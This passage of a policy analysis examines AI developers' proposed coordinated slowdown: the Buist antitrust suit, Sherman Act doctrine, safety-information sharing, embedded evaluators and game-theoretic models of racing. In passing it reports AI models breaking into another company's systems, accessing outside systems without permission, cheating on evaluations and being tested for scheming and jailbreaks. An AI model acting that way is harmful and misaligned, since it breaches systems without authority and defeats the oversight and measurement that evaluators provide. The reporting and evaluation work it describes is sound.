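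Direct evidence supports the safety explanation. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission. Duball summarizes New York Times reporting on company emails, which indicate that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that its executives had called for faster testing. If that account is right, haste had already weakened precautions at a leading developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) adds that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the essay and, with no company to protect, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives."

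Companies can fear accidents for commercial reasons. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and a worse incident could bring larger claims and stricter laws. A company might want to slow down to avoid those losses even if its managers cared nothing for the public. In terms of the earlier two-company example, the incidents raised each company's estimate of h, the expected loss from racing, which makes racing less attractive.

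The timing fits both explanations, because AI became more dangerous and compute bills grew during 2026, and a company worried about either would have become keener on a slowdown. The terms a company proposes are better evidence. Amodei asked for evaluators, tests and speed limits on AI that improves itself, whereas a developer that wanted to save money would ask for a limit on chips or data centers. The speed limits would restrict the automated research that Mowshowitz describes as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so they are an odd choice for a company looking only for savings. They have not yet restricted Anthropic, however, because no law imposes them and its rivals have not agreed to them.

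Both explanations can be true of the same company. A slowdown that also saves the participating companies money would be easier to sustain, but it would look more like a cartel, and a group of plaintiffs soon accused the developers of forming one.

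## The antitrust lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that grew out of xAI. In the case, Buist v. Anthropic PBC, the subscribers accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow how fast they improve competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). If the subscribers are right, the companies broke the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by making an agreement that many safety advocates had asked for.

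### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must prove an agreement between separate companies, though an unwritten common plan that each knowingly joins is enough. A company acting alone cannot break section 1, so a developer may delay its own models for as long as it likes, even in response to a rival's slowdown, provided the two have not agreed to slow down.

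Courts treat some agreements, most famously price fixing, as illegal "per se," without asking why the companies made them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output ordinarily fall into the same category, because they are so likely to harm competition. The government can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

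For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have produced the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, so the court's choice of method matters a great deal.

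### How courts might treat each kind of coordination

No court has yet ruled on a slowdown among AI developers. The likely treatment of four arrangements is as follows.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment | Why | What would raise the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint pause | High risk of outright condemnation | Competitors agree to stop developing or releasing products | Binding commitments and penalties |
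| Joint limit on pace | High risk, though with less precedent | Competitors agree how quickly their products may improve | A fixed speed or shared release dates |
| Shared safety standard | Rule of reason | A standard can improve products without limiting how many companies sell | Rules that shut out rivals or work as a hidden speed limit |
| Exchange of test results | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Nobody promises to hold anything back | Details of unreleased models, launch dates or prices |

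The antitrust risk also depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but high if they all sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

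A limit on pace is less familiar to courts, since the companies could still sell as many subscriptions as they liked. The closest precedent is a 1969 lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided the question, but the government had treated an agreement about the speed of innovation as a restraint of trade. The carmakers were accused of holding back technology that would protect the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it, though that difference would help them only if a court were willing to consider safety.

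Safety standards are common in other industries, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them, but companies can still abuse them. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, a maker of steel electrical conduit had argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and had packed a standards meeting with people who voted to keep it out of a widely used code. An AI standard would be easier to defend if it described what a safe model must do and let each company decide how and when to meet it.

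Exchanging test results is safer still, but an agreement to exchange information can itself break the law if it weakens competition. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead wrote that access to unreleased models and private safety research may face greater uncertainty. A developer that knows its rival's next model is weak, or six months away, has less reason to hurry.

### What the subscribers allege

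The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok, and want to represent everyone in the United States who does. They are asking for a jury trial, an injunction against the alleged agreement and treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' loss).

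The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." The sequence below combines Stan's account with Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Plaintiffs' interpretation |
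| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Employees cite pressure "not to unilaterally slow" AI development | Coordination was beginning |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for industry-wide pacing | Offer |
| September 12 | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, respond favorably | Acceptance |
| September 14 | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption | Intent to go ahead despite the legal risk |
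| September 15 | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Confirmation |

Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The plaintiffs reply that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency ordered the companies to coordinate. They argue that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves they meant to continue anyway.

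Both remarks are less damaging when read in full. Amodei asked for permission to hold conversations, which is different from admitting to an agreement. Altman was discussing consistent federal safety requirements, and said OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, by which he could have meant testing and audits. A company may also ask for legal protection because it has not yet made a deal and wants to know whether it can.

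The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among companies that are supposed to compete. They accept that each developer may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Nick Rowley, their lead attorney, argues that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" would make AI more dangerous.

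None of the companies immediately replied when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. By early December, news coverage had not reported a formal answer, a motion to dismiss or a ruling, so any account of the companies' defense is a prediction. The delay is not unusual, because federal rules allow a defendant up to 60 days to respond if it agrees to skip formal delivery of the complaint, and companies often negotiate more time.

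### Whether public statements can amount to an agreement

The companies will probably rely on Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, a 2007 Supreme Court decision. Telephone customers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive's remark to a newspaper that competing in a neighbor's territory might make money but would not be right. The Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. Plaintiffs must offer facts that point to an agreement, rather than to similar decisions made separately.

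The AI subscribers' best precedent is probably Interstate Circuit v. United States, from 1939. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter, naming all eight, that asked them to impose minimum ticket prices and a ban on double features at rival cinemas. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it with one another. But each knew the others had received the same proposal, each risked losing business if it complied alone, and they largely went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy.

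Every competitor could see Amodei's essay, and he argued that coordination would let companies slow down without losing commercial advantage. This resembles the film distributors' case, but the distributors went on to change their contracts, while the AI subscribers have not shown that the four developers changed anything. OpenAI halted training on September 20, but that was after the lawsuit and followed an incident with its own model. Nobody has published an agreed speed, a starting date or a way to tell whether a company has broken its promise. An executive who expresses the opinion that the industry should slow down has not promised to slow down if rivals do.

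Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more than the friendly replies to Amodei do. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies' contacts had begun several weeks earlier, so executives could have reached an understanding before the essay appeared. They may equally have spent those weeks comparing security problems. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, and the case against it seems to depend largely on Musk's public reply.

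If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand meeting notes, messages and training schedules, and find out what the companies discussed. The statements and the talks together might persuade a judge to let the case proceed, but they would not by themselves prove that the companies had agreed to slow down.

Developers have said they race because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Plaintiffs could later use that explanation against them. If the developers all slowed down at once, a court could infer that each had expected the others to do the same, since slowing down alone would have been against its interests. A developer would then need a separate reason for its decision, as OpenAI had in August after its models broke into Hugging Face.

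### Whether subscribers have lost anything

The plaintiffs claim that subscribers are paying for products that will improve more slowly than they would under competition. Antitrust law protects customers from worse products as well as higher prices. But the plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, and they would struggle to show that any of their subscriptions had become less valuable in that time. Their request for an injunction is stronger than their claim for damages because an injunction requires only a threatened loss.

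Measuring the loss would also be difficult. An expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, then subtract any benefit from greater safety. If a pause freed compute, existing customers might get faster service or higher usage limits, which would offset some of the harm.

Suppose that 50 million people pay $20 a month, or $12 billion a year, and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They would lose $600 million in a year, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount, because antitrust defendants have no right to make the others contribute. That would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash after its listing. But business customers could also sue, and the damages would grow every year the agreement lasted.

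For companies this rich, the injunction and the search through their internal messages may matter more than the subscribers' damages. The injunction could end a slowdown that had taken months to negotiate. Executives may also worry more about personal criminal liability than about damages the company can afford.

### Whether safety can justify a slowdown

The main obstacle for the developers is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not override that choice because it judged competition to be dangerous. The Court ruled against limits on benefits for college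 athletes in 2021 and repeated that it does not give restraints special treatment just because they serve important social goals.

The developers could answer that frontier AI differs from engineering services. A collapsed bridge injures people nearby, while Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Customers comparing two chatbots have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly benefit strangers, so competing developers may take too few of them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The risk to strangers is a good argument for changing the law, but a much weaker defense under the present law, because it is still an argument that competition is dangerous.

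In 1993, a federal appeals court was more receptive to leading universities that the government had accused of fixing financial aid. The court sent the case back for fuller consideration of the universities' claim that their agreement helped poorer students and gave more people access to good colleges. But the court could also describe that benefit as wider choice for students, which competition is supposed to produce.

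Developers could try something similar by presenting safety as part of a product's quality. Customers want models that do not leak their data or attack other systems, but cannot easily check this themselves. A common test would help them compare products, and companies could then compete to do well on it. That would justify a shared test or standard, but not a limit on how fast a company may improve a model that passes.

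Even under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs could point to less restrictive alternatives. For example, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and expanded monitoring without a promise from any rival to do the same. The developers would correctly reply that OpenAI's precautions do nothing about a dangerous model built by someone else. This is the best practical argument for coordination, but a judge could say that the developers should take it to Congress.

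### Guidance, partial protection and proposed exemptions

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies could consult for more than two decades. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the guidelines included a safe harbor for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The safe harbor did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so it would probably not have protected a joint pause.

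The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The underlying law stayed the same, but lawyers lost the agencies' account of how they would apply it. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Felstead reports that several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

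The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives companies that do research together some protection in antitrust suits. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint research venture. If the members notify the agencies, anyone who successfully sues over the venture as notified gets only actual damages rather than triple damages. In the example above, that would reduce the damages from $1.8 billion to $600 million.

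The act suits a joint research project on AI safety much better than it suits a slowdown. Its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Four developers could therefore set up a laboratory to study dangerous models under the act's protection, but that protection would not cover a promise to train their own models more slowly. The act also protects organizations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in those organizations.

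A developer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that the department quickly issued several such letters to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favorable letter makes a lawsuit by the department less likely but does not rule one out. It also does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit.

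The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and those that follow its terms have a defense against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To do the same for a slowdown, it would have to find a possible threat to national defense or preparedness, and the attorney general would have to conclude that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Trump, who opposes a slowdown, is unlikely to sponsor one. His White House accord does not provide the same defense, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that companies gain no immunity merely because officials know of their agreement or encourage it.

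Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The word "sought" in the title suggests that the provision had run into trouble by September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

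Others were also suspicious of the companies' requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. When developers sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown in October, the administration called the request "moat-digging," or building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse."

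A developer that feared a race would want a binding law, and an antitrust exemption that let it coordinate with competitors until Congress passed one, but a developer that wanted to protect its market share might ask for both too. The breadth of the exemption is better evidence of motive, since permission to agree on release dates would help a would-be cartel much more than permission to compare dangerous test results.

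In a survey of a panel of antitrust experts for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer favored guidance over an exemption. One contributor warned that industries have often used safety to excuse anticompetitive standards. Another said that weighing lost competition against safety goes beyond the agencies' authority and expertise. On November 17, the panel was still discussing guidance as something the agencies might provide, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued any that settled the question. No public waiver for the developers appears to have followed either.

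This uncertainty can discourage companies that want to cooperate and give an excuse to those that do not. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law gives a developer a serious legal reason to refuse a joint pause, but a much less convincing reason to refuse to share a method for detecting dangerous behavior.

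### Why fewer developers means more legal risk

Having only a few frontier developers makes a slowdown easier to negotiate and check, but it also gives any agreement among them more power over customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, for the business market in AI models at the end of 2025. Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, for a total of 88 percent. Each alone exceeded the old 20 percent safe harbor.

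Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. These three shares give 1,600 + 729 + 441, or 2,770, without counting any other company. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Shares of the subscription market in the Buist case may be quite different, but the companies could hardly argue that an agreement among all four defendants was too small to matter.

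The companies could argue that Meta and Chinese developers would still compete with them. The stronger that competition is, the less the agreement would do for safety, because customers and investors could move to a developer that had not slowed down. Adding those developers to the agreement would make the slowdown more effective but leave customers with even fewer alternatives. Arguing in court that the agreement did not slow the market much would also conflict with the companies' public claim that it made AI safer by slowing development.

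In the repeated game, pacing lasts only if companies notice cheating quickly and respond to it. This requires clear limits, regular reports and consequences for breaking the rules, which Felstead observes would also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. A vague promise to be careful is safer in court, but a rival has little reason to rely on it.

Felstead's preferred solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, even if there are only a few of them. The law could also cover developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. But Congress would have to pass it, and the same concentration of money and market power makes many members distrust anything the companies ask for.

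## Sharing safety research and test results between competitors

Antitrust law gives AI developers more freedom to share safety information than to coordinate a slowdown, and competitors do share some. How much they share depends largely on how valuable the information is to a competitor.

### What a company gives away

A developer can gain from publishing its safety work. Outside researchers may spot mistakes in it, and if it helps rivals have fewer accidents, the whole industry faces less public anger and fewer strict laws.

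Some safety methods also make products better. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior was better. OpenAI later used the same basic approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and its rivals could use it too.

Sharing a strong test result on an unreleased model warns rivals of what is coming, and sharing a bad one may put off investors just before a funding round. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some safety information because criminals could use it, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

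| Type of safety work | Value to rivals | What else it could reveal | Likely willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of accidents and attacks | Low | Poor security, or a method criminals could copy | High once the company has fixed the problem |
| Tests for dangerous behavior | Low to moderate | What the company worries about | Fairly high |
| Results on released models | Low, since rivals can test these models themselves | Embarrassing flaws | Moderate |
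| Results on unreleased models | High | Capabilities and launch plans | Low |
| Training methods that make models both safer and more useful | High | How the company builds its products | Low |
| Measurements of research speed | High | Compute, staffing and the size of the company's lead | Very low |

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) accessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

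| What OpenAI tested | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a model keeps to its developer's rules when a user asks it to break them | Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best |
| Whether a model resists jailbreaks | Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Whether a model invents facts | Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but invented more |
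| Whether a model schemes against the people in charge of it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often |

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between the models. For one test of conflicting instructions, its testers found prompts that worked against OpenAI's own models and then used the same prompts on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak test, errors by the automated grader made Claude look worse.

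OpenAI learned from Anthropic's test results, which pointed to weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including cooperation with misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Anthropic also tried less conventional scenarios, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI had not prioritized in its own testing.

Neither company gave up much. Any customer could already use the models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results on August 27, so it could say its newer model had improved on several of the weaknesses. OpenAI raised $8.3 billion that month, which suggests fundraising does not always stop a company from publishing unflattering results, though these results were mixed rather than alarming.

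OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested that standard testing tools would make "future iterations" easier. One exercise on released models is weak evidence that either company would let its rival test an unreleased one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, gives developers a more permanent channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No start-ups are members, and neither is SpaceXAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

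In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying advances in capability. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much members exchange or whether they hold back anything important.

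Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that this had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Forum members could help one another by sharing signs of suspicious accounts, but Meserole said antitrust concerns had made them cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not talked at all about stopping it.

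This is fairly good evidence that the legal fear is real. All the members that sell access to their models would gain commercially from stopping distillation, so they have little reason to use antitrust law as an excuse here. But the Just Security article is by people with an interest in the argument, since they helped develop a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect this kind of cooperation.

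### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also share secrets with an outside evaluator instead of a rival. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Evaluators had limited freedom to publish under the older arrangements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

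In October, six METR employees embedded at Anthropic as evaluators received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The four are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' inner workings.

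| Evaluator | Work | What it can publish | What the developer can remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
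| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Spends four months checking whether models work against their developers | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other private information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyzes models during training | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

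OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay gives a company time to fix a security hole before criminals learn of it, but it could keep bad news from investors until a funding round closes. METR, Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when redactions affect their conclusions, which makes it harder for a company to hide a problem completely.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to it. Transluce will give its full findings, including those on internal models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

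Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with "scoped rules of access." *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

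### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR lives on donations and receives free model use from developers.

Some arrangements leave more room for conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of what it was spending on compute for future models in early 2026. This is a small expense for Anthropic, but an evaluator could come to depend on it. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them.

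OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Refusing payment does not remove every conflict of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its October terms, which bar the company from vetoing METR's reports, but the point about authority still holds because no law requires Anthropic to give METR access.

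### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's first long stay at Anthropic began on August 12, a month before Amodei promised embedded evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data over eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

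Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any private information from this assessment, a much broader power than the one it described in October. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

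METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe AI's effect on the company's research speed. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the report was less sure. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

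The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as one sign of a highly capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR would have had a much weaker basis for either judgment.

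A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted assessment. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would not help rivals unless someone leaked it, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is a weaker argument against providing one than against publishing the full assessment.

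### Whether raising money makes companies more secretive

Anthropic's heavy redactions to the November report came less than two weeks before the company priced its listing. In METR's report on early 2026, by contrast, the redacted information was not important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The difference may reflect the reports' subjects rather than growing secrecy. The November report covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which rivals would find far more useful than the earlier report's findings on whether models might misbehave inside companies.

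A company preparing to go public might even want investors to know that its research had doubled in speed. If the August wording was cautious for a financial reason, the reason seems at least as likely to be fear of regulation as fear of disappointing shareholders.

As a counterexample, OpenAI reviewed an unfavorable METR post about GPT-5.6 Sol and let METR publish it in June, the month OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing. METR reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in the same setup. The cheating made the model's abilities very hard to measure.

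Company rankings do not settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency, even though it had already filed to go public. xAI, whose parent SpaceX went public in June, fell from fourth to seventh. These are overall safety grades, and many things besides going public could have changed them.

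All of this evidence is anecdotal. A proper test would compare how many safety papers each company published per researcher, and how long it took to publish finished work, before and after large funding rounds. Even then, a company might publish less because its research had become more dangerous to share.

### Why sharing can last when a pause cannot

The earlier two-company example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose each company in the $2,000 billion market makes one safety finding per period. Sharing a finding prevents accidents at the rival, which reduces each company's expected losses by $1 billion. But the rival also gains 0.1 percent of the market, or $2 billion, at the expense of the company that shared.

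If both companies share, each is $2 billion better off than if neither does. A company gains $3 billion if it takes its rival's finding and hides its own. That is $1 billion more than it would gain by sharing, but it loses $2 billion in every later period if the rival stops sharing. Sharing therefore lasts if the discount factor is at least one third, compared with 0.6 for pacing.

A safety method that also improves products is harder to share. If withholding it shifted 1 percent of the market, the gain from doing so would rise to $19 billion, and companies would need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep sharing. An agreement to exchange such methods could be more fragile than a joint pause.

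Higher valuations can also discourage sharing. In a market worth $400 billion, sharing the first finding would cost the company only $0.4 billion, so it would share even if it got nothing back. In the larger market, it would share only in return for something. As with racing, this assumes that the expected harm from accidents does not grow with the market.

Another practical advantage of sharing over a pause is that companies can start small. OpenAI could let Anthropic test four released models without promising anything about the next one, and could stop if it got nothing useful back.

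Selective sharing is harder to prevent. A company can publish ten harmless findings and hide an alarming one, and its rival cannot retaliate if it doesn't know the hidden finding exists. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem if they have enough access to find what the company left out.

To police a slowdown, rivals would need to know how fast each company is improving its models, which is also the hardest information to share. An evaluator can publish its conclusion and withhold the evidence, as METR did, but rivals would then have to trust its judgment. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A pause would also have to cover models still in development, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents Transluce from publishing results on those.

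## Agreements designed to change the incentive to race

Two companies can swap minor safety findings with little trust, because neither loses much if the other stops. A slowdown puts far more money at risk, so several proposals try to change how much a company gains by racing or loses by holding back.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe what makes cooperation more likely. They define cooperation as a company continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety while competing in other ways, which is a smaller commitment than slowing down.

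Suppose a company earns *a* if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects to earn more by cooperating when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Each condition changes one of these five numbers.

| Condition | Meaning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | Higher *p* |
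| Shared Upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Higher *a* |
| Low Exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | Higher *b* |
| Low Advantage | A company gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival | Lower *c* |
| Shared Downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | Lower *d* |

In the earlier example of two companies in a $2,000 billion market, racing pays $150 billion more than pacing whatever the rival does, so a company has reason to race even if it trusts its rival to pace. If a penalty cut *c*, the payoff from racing while the rival paces, from $1,150 billion to $950 billion, a company would pace if it thought its rival was more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If compensation also raised *b*, the payoff from pacing while the rival races, from $750 billion to $850 billion, that threshold would fall to 50 percent.

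### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

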